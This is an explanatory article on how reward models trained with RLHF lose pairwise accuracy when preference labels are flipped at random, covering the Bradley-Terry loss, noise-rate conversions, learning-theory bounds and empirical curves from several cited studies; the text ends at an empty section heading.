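# Reward model accuracy when preference labels are flipped at random

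## What is a label-flip experiment, and how is its accuracy curve read?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a numerical score. Developers of language models train it on human judgements about which of two responses is better, then use its scores to train a chatbot to give responses that people prefer. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some of the judgements are wrong, because annotators misread, tire or guess. A label-flip experiment tests how much such errors matter. Researchers reverse a known share of the judgements, train a reward model on the altered data, and check how often it still picks the better response in pairs whose judgements they didn't change. They repeat this for several shares and plot an accuracy curve, with the share of reversed judgements on the horizontal axis and accuracy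 on the vertical axis.

Researchers cannot count the real errors in a dataset, because it comes with no list of wrong labels, so they inject errors of their own. The statistical model in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), for instance, allows for reversed labels at an unknown rate, which the researchers have to infer from held-out comparisons. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) likewise note in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* that the true preference probabilities are usually unknown. When researchers inject errors, they know the rate of those errors and which pairs are affected, and they can vary the rate while keeping everything else the same. The injected errors add to any errors already in the dataset, which are called baseline noise.

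### Preference pairs, scores and the loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that records which response the annotator preferred. The preferred response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations from the AI company Anthropic, is a common source of such pairs. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) used 160,800 of its pairs for training and 8,552 for testing. One HH-RLHF prompt asks why people call Lucifer the "morning star". One response traces the name to the planet Venus, which is bright in the morning sky, and the other claims that Lucifer is itself a planet. A flip swaps which response is chosen and which is rejected, without changing either text.

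Developers usually build the scorer by adding one linear layer to a pretrained language model, according to Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. The language model turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, and the linear layer computes a weighted sum of that list. The sum is the score, written r(x, y) for prompt x and response y.

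The label doesn't give the score a response deserves, only that one response beat another. Training therefore needs a rule that links scores to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(preferred response wins) = σ(m), where m = r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) and σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The difference m is the reward margin. The sigmoid function σ turns it into a probability: a margin of zero gives 50%, and a large positive margin gives nearly 100%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all training pairs:

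L = −log σ(m)

Suppose the model gives the preferred response a score of 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The margin is 1, the model's probability for the recorded choice is σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If an experimenter flips the label, the scores stay the same, but the margin becomes −1, the probability falls to about 0.27, and the loss rises to about 1.31. Training on this pair will now lower the better response's score and raise the worse one's.

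The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, therefore treats reward-model training as logistic regression on score differences and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality. It recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration (whether its probabilities match observed frequencies) and its downstream results.

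Label-flip experiments mostly report pairwise accuracy, which is the share of held-out pairs (pairs not used in training) in which the model scores the preferred response higher. Random guessing gives 50%. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so a margin of 0.01 in the right direction counts the same as a margin of 5.

### Running the experiment

The procedure is short:

1. Split a preference dataset into training pairs and held-out pairs.
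2. Choose a flip rate η, say 20%, and swap the preferred and rejected responses in that share of the training pairs, picked at random.
3. Train a reward model on the result, with the same architecture, learning rate and number of epochs (full passes over the data) as in every other run.
4. Measure pairwise accuracy on the held-out pairs, to which the experimenter has added no flips.
5. Repeat at other flip rates, zero included, and at each rate with several random seeds.

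In his version of the experiment, Wu trained reward models for one epoch each at flip rates of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 50%. He used five seeds per rate for the 86-million-parameter model and three for the 2-billion-parameter model, for a total of forty trained models and two accuracy curves, one for each model size.

The held-out pairs stay unflipped to isolate the effect of label noise, which is the reason *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives for its own uncontaminated test set. If the experimenter also flipped 30% of the test labels, a reward model that orders 70% of pairs correctly would appear to score 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), even though it had become no worse. The unflipped test labels may still contain errors from the original data.

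Two runs at the same flip rate but with different seeds will differ a little, because the seed determines random choices such as the order of the pairs and the starting values of the new scoring layer. The limited size of the test set adds more uncertainty. An accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about half a percentage point on 8,552 pairs, and about one point on 2,000 pairs, the number that *ABC-Align* (2026) holds out in a recent experiment of this type. A one-point dip between neighbouring flip rates in a single run is therefore weak evidence that the extra flips lowered accuracy.

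The set of flipped pairs should normally stay fixed. Qu and colleagues, who train chatbots directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model, use the same flipped pairs for every method they compare at a given flip rate and seed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also keeps the noisy labels fixed throughout training. Redrawing the flips at every epoch would be an easier test, because the model would see many pairs under both labels and could not settle into memorisation, which means fitting individual training labels, including the wrong ones.

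Step 2 does not specify how to pick the pairs. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flip each label independently with probability η. *ABC-Align* uses the same rule, at 5, 10 and 20%, to imitate an imperfect automatic labeller. Wu instead flips a fixed fraction of the pairs. Under independent flipping, the share of labels actually flipped varies around η, but only slightly in a large dataset. With 160,800 pairs and η = 30%, the expected number of flips is 48,240, with a standard deviation of about 184, or a tenth of a percentage point. With 1,000 pairs, the standard deviation would be about 1.4 points. For datasets of the usual size, the two schemes can therefore be treated as the same experiment.

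They share a stronger assumption, that every pair is equally likely to be mislabeled. Human annotators presumably make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators that behave this way, as a more realistic alternative to randomly injected noise. Their chance of labeling a pair correctly is σ(βΔ), where Δ is the gap between the two true scores and β sets the annotation quality. At the default β = 1, they are correct 55% of the time when the gap is 0.2 and 95% of the time when it is 3. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* also draws its noisy labels from a Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of its 300,000 labels differ from their noiseless versions. Because these errors are concentrated among close pairs, the results do not belong on the same curve as those for uniform flips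 at η = 33.6%.

### Flipped labels and redrawn labels

A bigger trap for the reader is random replacement. Here the experimenter picks a share ρ of the labels and redraws each one at random, ignoring what it was before. With two possible labels, the redraw is a fair coin toss, and half the time it lands on the original label. The flip rate is therefore only half the replaced share:

η ≈ ρ / 2

Making labels "50% random" flips about 25% of them, and making them "100% random" flips about 50%, which leaves no information about the original preferences. Flipping 30% of the labels degrades them as much as replacing 60% with coin tosses.

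Flipping and random replacement are easy to confuse because researchers have used both. In the work on image classifiers that Shen and colleagues cite, a random class replaces the true one. They contrast this with preference data, where they model an error as a swap. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) does use random replacement with preferences, though to rank items rather than score text. Its ranking stayed within its accuracy target with up to 40% of judgements replaced by coin tosses, when the judgements were otherwise fairly reliable. That is equivalent to a flip rate of about 20%. A "noise rate" given without a definition is therefore ambiguous. Duan and colleagues train on 40,000 pairs at noise rates from 0.1 to 0.4, and the top rate means 40% wrong labels under flipping but 20% under replacement.

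The conversion changes again with graded labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues train on judgements with seven levels, from −3 (the second response is much better) through 0 (a tie) to 3 (the first is much better). Their "random" condition redraws a share of the labels uniformly from all seven levels. If a pair was not originally a tie, three of the seven outcomes reverse the preference, one makes it a tie, and three keep its direction, though perhaps not its strength.

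| Share of labels redrawn | Two-way labels: flipped | Seven-level labels: reversed | Seven-level labels: turned into ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.5% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 25% | 21.4% | 7.1% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 32.1% | 10.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 42.9% | 14.3% |

The "50% random" condition of Afsharrad and colleagues corresponds roughly, but not exactly, to a flip rate of 25%, because a tie removes a label rather than reversing it. Plotting this condition at η = 50% would overstate the model's robustness to flipped labels.

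### Reading the vertical axis

The baseline on the accuracy axis is 50%, the accuracy of random guessing, so the quantity to watch is above-chance accuracy, which is pairwise accuracy minus 50 points. A reward model that falls from 70% to 65% loses a quarter of its above-chance accuracy, though the drop looks small on an axis that starts at zero.

Some papers instead report retained accuracy, which is accuracy after flipping divided by accuracy without flipping. Shen and colleagues do so for a flip rate of 30%. This measure makes a model look better than it is, because even random guessing scores high. If accuracy without flipping is 70%, guessing, which is right 50% of the time, has a retained accuracy of 50/70, or 71%.

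Converting is simple if one knows the clean accuracy. Call it A, in percent, and let R be the retained accuracy as a fraction. Accuracy after flipping is then RA, and the share of above-chance accuracy that survives is

(RA − 50) / (A − 50)

Two retained accuracies from Shen and colleagues' table show the difference this makes. The clean accuracies below, 70% and 75%, are assumed for illustration.

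With A = 70 and R = 78.9%, the lowest figure in their table, accuracy after flipping is 0.789 × 70 = 55.2%. That leaves 5.2 of the original 20 points above chance, or about 26%. On these assumptions, a model that retains nearly 79% of its accuracy has lost about three quarters of what it had learned about the preferences.

With A = 75 and R = 95%, which are close to the best figures in the table, accuracy after flipping is 71.3% and the surviving share is 21.3 / 25, or about 85%. The two scales give roughly similar results here.

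The assumed A matters most when R is low. At R = 78.9%, raising A from 65 to 75 raises the surviving share from about 9% to about 37%. At R = 95%, the same change raises it only from 78% to 85%. Readers therefore need the model's starting accuracy to interpret a low retained accuracy, but can fairly safely interpret a high one without it.

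## Why can accuracy survive wrong labels, and where must it collapse?

Random flips weaken a preference without reversing it, as long as they affect fewer than half of the labels. Take two responses, A and B, and let q be the probability that an annotator prefers A. After flipping, a label can favour A because the annotator preferred A and the label stayed as it was, or because the annotator preferred B and the experimenter flipped the label. The two probabilities add up to

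P(label favours A) = (1 − η)q + η(1 − q) = η + (1 − 2η)q

Subtracting one half gives

P(label favours A) − ½ = (1 − 2η)(q − ½)

Flipping labels at random with probability η multiplies the preference's distance from one half by 1 − 2η. This factor is positive whenever η is below 50%, so most labels still favour the response that most annotators prefer. If 80% of annotators prefer A, 62% of the labels favour A at η = 30%, and 56% do at η = 40%. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues, 2021) gives the same formula for classification with two classes. Preference labelling is a case of this, with "A is better" and "B is better" as the classes.

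### From labels to scores

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the model's probability for each pair, σ(m), equals the share of labels that favour A. Call that share p. The ideal margin is then

m = log(p / (1 − p))

which is positive whenever p is above one half. Since flipping never moves p across one half while η is below 50%, the ideal model orders every pair as it would have done without flips, and its pairwise accuracy on the unflipped test set stays the same.

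The ideal accuracy curve is therefore a step. Below η = 50%, accuracy stays at the level the clean labels allow. At exactly 50%, every pair has p = ½, the labels carry no information, and accuracy is 50%. Above 50%, 1 − 2η is negative and the model learns the reverse of the true preferences, so a model that scores 70% without flips would score 30% at η = 80%. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988), one of the founding papers on random label noise, explains that errors at a rate of 50% destroy all information about the rule to be learned, and that above 50% the labels carry information about its opposite.

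The result depends on errors being equally likely in both directions. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) derives the best possible classifier for noisy labels when the two classes have different flip rates. If 40% of positive labels are flipped and no negative labels are, the classifier that best predicts the noisy labels calls an example positive only when the probability that its true label is positive exceeds 83%. With equal flip rates, the threshold is 50%.

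The order of the two scores survives flipping, but the size of the margin doesn't. Consider a pair on which all annotators agree, so that q = 1. After flipping, a share 1 − η of labels favours the better response. Setting σ(m) = 1 − η and solving for m gives the ideal margin for a certain label:

m = log((1 − η) / η)

The ideal margin is 2.20 at η = 10%, 1.39 at 20%, 0.85 at 30%, 0.41 at 40% and 0 at 50%. Without flips there is no finite ideal margin, because the loss on a label that is certain keeps falling as the margin grows. Even a 10% flip rate therefore changes the scores a great deal, but that change doesn't affect pairwise accuracy, which depends only on the margin's sign.

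### Why real curves bend before 50%

Real datasets are finite, and a weaker preference takes more labels to detect. Suppose that in some group of similar pairs, clean labels favour the more detailed response 52% of the time. At η = 30%, that share falls to 50.8%. The standard error of a share estimated from n labels is about 0.5/√n in both cases, so flipping shrinks the margin above 50% without reducing the sampling noise. Putting the share two standard errors above 50% takes 2,500 clean labels, or 15,625 labels at η = 30%, which is 6.25 times as many.

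In general, the signal shrinks by 1 − 2η, and the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the signal. Each flipped label is therefore worth about (1 − 2η)² of a clean one, and a dataset of n pairs has an effective sample size of

n_eff ≈ n(1 − 2η)²

The table applies this rule to 160,800 pairs, the number on which Wu trained his reward models, and adds the ideal margins from above.

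| Flip rate η | An 80% preference becomes | Ideal margin for a certain label | Information kept per label | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | unbounded | 100% | 160,800 |
| 10% | 74% | 2.20 | 64% | 102,900 |
| 20% | 68% | 1.39 | 36% | 57,900 |
| 30% | 62% | 0.85 | 16% | 25,700 |
| 40% | 56% | 0.41 | 4% | 6,400 |
| 45% | 53% | 0.20 | 1% | 1,600 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

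The effect of this loss on accuracy depends on how much accuracy the model would lose with fewer clean pairs. Assume, for illustration, that a model scores 70% on the full clean dataset and loses one point each time the number of pairs halves. At η = 30%, keeping 16% of the information is equivalent to about 2.6 halvings, so accuracy would be 67.4%. It would be 65.4% at η = 40% and 63.4% at η = 45%, then fall the remaining 13 points to chance between η = 45% and η = 50%. Accuracy would therefore decline slowly over most of the range and then drop steeply, in a rounded version of the ideal step.

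By the same reasoning, accuracy should start to drop steeply at a lower flip rate when the dataset is small. With 2,000 pairs, a 30% flip rate leaves an effective sample of 320, which may be too few to learn much from. If the rule holds, a reward model trained on 160,800 pairs with 30% flips should score about as well as one trained on 25,700 unflipped pairs, which is easy to test.

The factor (1 − 2η)² is exact only in the weak-signal limit, where clean labels are close to coin tosses. When clean labels are nearly certain, the first flips cost more. Statisticians measure how precisely data pin down an unknown quantity by its Fisher information, which Poyiadzi and colleagues use to derive their tests for label noise. In logistic regression, a clean label contributes q(1 − q) units of information about the margin. Carrying the flips through the same calculation gives the share of information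 that a label keeps:

(1 − 2η)² × q(1 − q) / (p(1 − p))

At q = ½, the fraction on the right equals 1 and the formula reduces to the simple rule. At q = 95%, a 10% flip rate leaves only 25% of the information, compared with 64% in the weak-signal limit. More is lost because clean labels at q = 95% rarely disagree, so each one is strong evidence, and a small share of random errors makes disagreement common.

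That 25% refers to information about the exact size of the margin. Working out which response is better is easier. The usual measure for a choice between two hypotheses is the Chernoff information, which sets how fast the chance of a wrong decision falls as labels accumulate. By this measure, a label with q = 95% keeps about 44% of its value at η = 10%. This is still well below 64%, so on a dataset with very consistent annotators, accuracy could fall at a lower flip rate than the table suggests.

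### The same factor in classification theory

Angluin and Laird arrive at the factor 1 − 2η by counting disagreements. They consider a learner that has a finite list of candidate rules, one of them correct, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest noisy labels. The correct rule disagrees with a share η of the labels, purely because of the flips. A rule that is wrong on a share d of examples disagrees with a share

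η + (1 − 2η)d

A rule that is wrong 10% of the time thus disagrees with 34% of the labels at η = 30%, while the correct rule disagrees with 30%. Without flips, the gap would be 10 percentage points instead of 4. The correct rule still disagrees with fewer labels in the long run, but the learner needs more examples to be confident that the gap isn't luck. Angluin and Laird's procedure for a related task, finding an upper limit on an unknown flip rate, needs a number of examples that grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², apart from logarithmic terms.

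Angluin and Laird show that the labels contain enough information to identify the best rule, but they also prove that finding it by minimising disagreements with the labels is computationally intractable in general, even for very simple rules. Developers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, such as the Bradley-Terry loss, and need some assurance that it also leads to the right rule.

Natarajan and colleagues prove a bound on how far a classifier's error on clean labels can exceed the lowest possible error. The bound applies to training with a weighted loss, in which the weights compensate for unequal flip rates. When the flip rates are equal, the weights are equal too, so the bound also covers ordinary training. The bound is the product of two factors. One shrinks as the data grow and as the model becomes better able to represent the right answer. The other is 2/(1 − 2η), where η is the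 flip rate. It rises from 2 without flips to 5 at η = 30% and 20 at η = 45%. A shortage of data or a poorly suited model can therefore raise the error more as flips increase.

### What the derivation assumes

The flat curve rests on the assumption that every pair has the same chance of being flipped. If the flip rate varies between recognisable kinds of pairs, an average below 50% is not enough. Angluin and Laird give an example with two kinds of item, both of which should be labelled positive. One kind makes up 10% of the data and has a flip rate of 60%, and the other makes up 90% and has a flip rate of 48%. The average flip rate is 49.2%, so the correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that wrongly labels the rarer kind negative disagrees with only 47.2%, so a learner that minimises disagreements will choose it over the correct rule. In preference data, the rarer kind might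 be pairs in which the worse response is long and confident and misleads most annotators. A reward model that can recognise such pairs will learn to rank them wrongly, however many labels it is trained on.

Variation in the flip rate is less harmful when every pair's rate stays below 50%. The factor 1 − 2η then differs from pair to pair but is always positive, so each preference keeps its direction. Errors concentrated among close pairs satisfy this condition if annotators label even the closest pairs correctly more than half the time.

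Annotators may also favour whichever response they read first. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, show that because swapping the two responses reverses the label, unequal error rates for the two positions average out to a single uniform rate. If the first response is better in 80% of pairs, and annotators mislabel half of the remaining pairs but none of the 80%, the equivalent flip rate is 10%. This averaging works when position is unrelated to the text. Nishimori and colleagues extend it to annotators who favour GPT-4's responses over GPT-3's regardless of quality, but the reduction looks less secure there because a reward model can recognise GPT-4's style from the text and learn to reward it, which it can't do with position.

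The model must also be flexible enough. The Bradley-Terry loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. For a pair with a margin of 5, the loss is 0.007 if the label is right and 5.007 if it is flipped, about seven times the loss for a pure guess. A flexible model can reduce this loss by shrinking the margin on such pairs, but a model with limited capacity may be unable to do so without reordering other pairs. Natarajan and colleagues cite a 2010 proof by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio that boosting methods built on a broad family of convex losses are inherently ill-suited to random label noise. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the margin, so a reward model that is too simple for its task could lose accuracy to random flips even with unlimited data.

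Poyiadzi and colleagues prove that a loss is robust to uniform flips, whatever the model's capacity, if its values at m and −m add up to the same constant for every m. They list the logistic loss, which is the same as the Bradley-Terry loss, as an example. This appears to be an error, since its two values add up to 1.39 at m = 0 and 5.01 at m = 5.

Even a reward model of unlimited size must give each response a single score, so its margins must add up. If B is 1 point above D and D is 1 point above C, then B is 2 points above C. Flipping compresses large margins more than small ones, so the margins implied by the labels no longer add up. Suppose the true scores are 5 for A, 4.8 for B, 2.4 for D and 0 for C, and annotators compare only A with C, B with D, and D with C. At η = 30%, the labels imply margins of 0.83 for A over C and 0.69 for both B over D and D over C. The model then places B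 1.39 above C and A only 0.83 above C, so it ranks B over A even though A's true score is higher. More labels of the same kind won't correct this, though direct comparisons of A with B would help. It is unclear how often this happens in real preference data, since it requires responses that annotators never compared directly and that are linked by chains of comparisons of different lengths.

Finally, the model must not memorise individual labels, because the derivation treats σ(m) as the share of labels that favour a response among many similar pairs. A large network that memorises labels doesn't learn those shares, and in the extreme case its accuracy falls from the first flips onwards. Training for a single epoch, as Wu did, gives the network less chance to memorise labels.

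### A theorem for preference optimisation

The effective sample size rule doesn't show which datasets can lose most of their information and still produce an accurate model. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, relate this to the geometry of the data. Their theorem is about preference optimisation, the direct training that Qu and colleagues use, rather than a separate reward model. It covers several losses, including that of direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known method of this kind. The trained language model still contains an implicit reward, which measures how much more likely a response has become since training began. Im and Li count a pair as correct when this reward is higher for the preferred response, so their measure corresponds to a reward model's pairwise accuracy.

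They represent each prompt by the vector that the language model computes for it just before choosing its next word, scaled to length 1, so that all prompts lie on a sphere. There are only two possible responses, each right for half of the prompts, and each half forms a cluster on the sphere. Concentration, written γ, measures how tightly the prompts in each cluster bunch around their average direction, and separation is the angle between the two average directions. When the clusters are tight and far apart, a simple boundary divides the prompts almost perfectly. The looser and closer together the clusters are, the more prompts fall near the boundary, where a small error in its position puts them on the wrong side.

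Early in training, the position of the boundary depends on the difference between the average vectors of the two labelled groups. Flips put some prompts in the wrong group, which on average multiplies this difference by 1 − 2η. If η is below 1/2, the difference gets shorter but keeps its direction on average. Sampling error doesn't shrink with it, so the error tilts the boundary more as the difference gets shorter.

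Im and Li prove that the share of misordered new pairs stays close to zero, for sufficiently separated clusters, as long as

η ≤ ½ − C × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N)

where N is the number of training pairs and C depends mainly on the separation. More data bring the limit closer to 50%, and looser clusters move it away. The factor (2 + γ)/γ is 2 at γ = 2 and 17 at γ = ⅛, so for the same C and N, the guarantee for the looser clusters stops 8.5 times as far below 50%. Put another way, the number of pairs needed to withstand a given flip rate grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2η)²), apart from logarithmic terms. This contains the same squared factor as the effective sample size rule, together with a penalty for low concentration.

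The theorem is more useful for showing the form of this dependence than as a numerical guarantee. It requires the clusters to be far apart, but it also caps their separation at a level that rises only slowly with N. Both conditions can hold only if N exceeds about 26 billion pairs, more than 100,000 times the size of Wu's training set. The theorem also assumes that training stops early, before the loss has fallen far, so it does not cover memorisation.

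The result also shows that, for any number of pairs and any clusters, expected accuracy is exactly 50% at η = 50%, and the curve is nearly straight around that point. Reversing every label in a dataset produces a model with exactly opposite predictions, so expected accuracy at flip rates of η and 1 − η must average 50%. The same argument applies to a separate reward model with a new linear scoring layer, provided that the layer's random starting values are as likely to be positive as negative. Reversing all the labels and the signs of those starting values then reverses every score throughout training. With finite data, the ideal step therefore becomes a slope through the point where the flip rate and expected accuracy are both 50%.

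Im and Li test the predicted role of geometry on artificial data and on a real language model. For the artificial data, they draw 512-dimensional vectors from clusters of known concentration, train a linear model at flip rates from 0 to 50%, and average the results over 100 runs. Accuracy withstands higher flip rates when the clusters are tighter and when there are more training examples, as the theorem predicts.

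For the language model, they fine-tune all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on two sets of statements that Anthropic built to evaluate model behaviour. One set is about a desire to remove safety precautions, and the other is about a willingness to make acausal trades, which are bargains between parties that cannot communicate. Within each set, the distance between the average vectors of the two groups of statements is 5.1 for safety precautions and 18.3 for acausal trades. Averaged over 10 runs, accuracy on acausal trades stays high up to a larger flip rate, while accuracy on safety precautions soon starts to fall roughly linearly. Two behaviours are a small sample, and they may differ in ways other than separation.

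Separation also depends partly on the model. Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B has the same number of parameters as the base model, but it separates the safety-precaution statements by 7.2 instead of 5.1, and its accuracy falls less when labels are flipped. The same dataset with the same flips can therefore produce a flatter curve in a model whose representations already distinguish the better response from the worse one.

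## Where does measured accuracy stay flat, and where does it fall?

In the experiments, accuracy drops slightly when 10% of the labels are flipped. By 30%, a typical reward model has lost about a quarter of its above-chance accuracy, and it loses most of the rest between 30% and 50%. This is roughly the rounded step that theory predicts, although one model loses far more by 30% on two datasets. Some researchers report that flips have almost no effect below 30 or 40%. Their claim is more accurate for easy test pairs than for hard ones, and it looks stronger on total accuracy than on above-chance accuracy.

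### The decline up to 30%

Wu measured the most complete accuracy curve for uniform flips, using DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Compared with training on unflipped labels, pairwise accuracy fell by 0.9 points at a flip rate of 10%, 2.5 points at 20%, 4.5 points at 30% and 17.4 points at 50%.

Wu reports only one set of accuracy drops and does not say which model they belong to, but it is almost certainly DeBERTa. The same table includes a statistical test that uses five seeds, and only DeBERTa had five. The drops also fit his description of DeBERTa's accuracy, which stays above 61% at flip rates up to 30% and reaches chance at 50%. If accuracy is exactly at chance when half the labels are flipped, the model scored 67.4% without flips and 62.9% at a flip rate of 30%.

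On these figures, accuracy falls by 0.9 points as the flip rate rises from 0% to 10%, by 1.6 points from 10% to 20%, and by 2.0 points from 20% to 30%. It then falls by 12.9 points from 30% to 50%, or about 6.5 points for every 10 percentage points of flips. Accuracy therefore falls from the start, and the decline steepens somewhere after 30%.

The drop in accuracy at a flip rate of 10% is small enough that a comparison between two models can miss it. Wu compared single models trained with and without flipped labels, scoring both on the same test pairs. The comparisons used McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The difference was significant in 64% of comparisons at a flip rate of 10%, and in all of them at 20% and above.

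Wu concludes that accuracy stays "virtually unchanged" at flip rates high enough to halve the average reward margin. For DeBERTa, the margin halves at a flip rate of 16.3%. Interpolating between his results at 10% and 20% gives an accuracy loss of about 1.9 points at that rate, or 11% of the model's accuracy above chance. "Virtually unchanged" fairly describes that loss on an ordinary accuracy chart, but not the loss at a 30% flip rate, where 26% of the above-chance accuracy is gone.

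Shen and colleagues also tested models on HH-RLHF at a flip rate of 30%, and all four lost more accuracy than Wu's DeBERTa. DeBERTa's retained accuracy works out to 93.3%, while theirs ranges from 78.9% to 92.7%. The two experiments used different models, and Shen and colleagues give one figure per model without error bars, so a single unlucky training run could explain the lowest result. Even so, the largest loss was about three times the smallest on the same dataset at the same flip rate, so one curve is not enough to establish the noise tolerance of HH-RLHF.

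### Differences between datasets

Shen and colleagues compared four public datasets of about 30,000 to 200,000 pairs each. Besides HH-RLHF, they used UltraFeedback, in which language models wrote and ranked the responses; LMSYS, a set of votes by users of the Chatbot Arena website; and SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety. They trained OPT-350M, TinyLlama-1B, Llama2-7B and Llama2-7B-chat on each dataset. They left out texts longer than 512 tokens (word fragments) and removed ties from LMSYS.

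The table shows the retained accuracy on held-out pairs at a flip rate of 30%. The last column converts it to above-chance accuracy, assuming every model scored 70% without flips.

| Dataset | Retained accuracy, range | Retained accuracy, average of four models | Above-chance accuracy kept, if clean accuracy is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 78.9–92.7% | 87.6% | 26–74% |
| UltraFeedback | 93.3–95.4% | 94.3% | 77–84% |
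| LMSYS | 92.4–95.4% | 94.3% | 73–84% |
| SafeRLHF | 84.9–94.4% | 90.7% | 47–80% |

Held-out accuracy falls in Shen and colleagues' own table, although they conclude that performance "remains unaffected by label flipping until 30-40% of labels are flipped". The median share of original accuracy retained, across sixteen results, is 93%. At that level, a model that started at 65% accuracy has lost 30% of its above-chance accuracy, and one that started at 80% has lost 19%. Even the best result, 95.4%, means a loss of 3.2 points for a model that started at 70%, which is modest given that nearly a third of the labels were flipped.

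How much accuracy falls depends about as much on the dataset as on the label flips. Reward models lose about 6% of their accuracy on average with UltraFeedback and LMSYS, and about 12% with HH-RLHF.

Shen and colleagues also looked for crossings, in which one dataset produces a worse reward model than another on clean labels but a better one on noisy labels. They found none. This is mildly reassuring for a developer choosing between datasets, since uniform errors would be unlikely to reverse the choice. But it is little evidence about robustness. If every reward model lost the same share of its above-chance accuracy at each flip rate, the accuracy curves would converge on 50% without crossing, whether that share was large or small.

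### Easy and hard comparisons

The search for crossings used RewardBench, a public benchmark that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response. Its four categories are Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. For Chat and Safety, Shen and colleagues report no significant effect until 40% of labels are flipped. For Chat Hard and Reasoning, most of their models were already too inaccurate for flips to make a visible difference. The finding that RewardBench scores are stable therefore rests on Chat and Safety, the two categories where the models were more accurate.

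Afsharrad and colleagues report figures for all four categories with a stronger model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the 8,677 training pairs of HelpSteer2, the source of the seven-level judgements described earlier. Instead of the Bradley-Terry loss, they used one that predicts the level of each judgement. They trained for five epochs with a single seed and selected checkpoints by accuracy on validation pairs whose labels they had not flipped.

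They add noise by replacing labels at random, so the equivalent flip rate is about half the share of labels replaced. This also creates ties, but their effect is too small to matter here.

| Labels redrawn | Equivalent flip rate | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench average | RM-Bench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 94.1% | 72.8% | 89.7% | 80.4% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
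| 25% | 12.5% | 93.0% | 67.8% | 88.5% | 72.2% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 89.4% | 63.6% | 87.8% | 61.9% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 87.2% | 54.8% | 74.3% | 72.4% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 54.2% | 44.1% | 48.0% | 66.8% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Accuracy on Safety is nearly flat up to an equivalent flip rate of 25%, where it has lost 5% of its above-chance accuracy. Chat Hard has lost 40% at the same rate, and at a flip rate of 37.5% it is less than 5 points above chance. The theory would predict this difference, because a subtle difference between responses takes many more labels to learn than an obvious one.

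Reasoning doesn't follow the pattern. Its score falls to 61.9%, then recovers to 72.4% as the labels get worse, and is still 66.8% when the labels carry no information. A model trained on random labels still ranks responses by something, such as length. It scores well above 50% in a category where that ranking tends to favor the better responses, and below 50% where it favors the worse ones. The expected score across many training runs is therefore chance, but a single run can land some way from it. The average of the other three categories keeps 93% of its above-chance accuracy with 12.5% of labels flipped, 85% with 25% flipped and 62% with 37.5% flipped, so it falls more slowly at first and then more sharply than the full average.

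In their main text, Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance with 25% of labels redrawn "matches the clean baseline". This is true on RM-Bench, a second benchmark of response pairs, but accuracy on RewardBench is 3.9 points lower. That drop could be partly luck if single runs can differ by almost 4 points for no obvious reason, as a separate test suggests. In that test, the researchers moved labels up or down by one level, which never reverses a preference, and the RewardBench averages for the four amounts of shifting were 82.8, 82.9, 80.8 and 84.6%, with no trend. The baseline may also not be a perfect match, because the clean RewardBench scores are identical to those in the paper's main results, for which the stated training length is eight epochs. The drop of 8.6 points at the next noise level is harder to dismiss.

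Accuracy also depends on which training pairs have wrong labels. Wu also trained sixteen models on targeted flips, reversing the 30% of training pairs with the highest reward margins for eight models and the 30% with the lowest for the other eight. Reversing the low-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both DeBERTa and Gemma, while reversing the high-margin pairs left it largely intact. This is surprising, because a low-margin pair carries little information about which response is better, so reversing it should do little harm. Wu suggests that low-margin pairs disproportionately influence what the model learns, but this needs its own test. These models do not belong on the curve for η = 30%, because every label in the targeted group is wrong. That makes the case closer to Angluin and Laird's example of a recognisable group with a flip rate above 50%.

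### The curves on one scale

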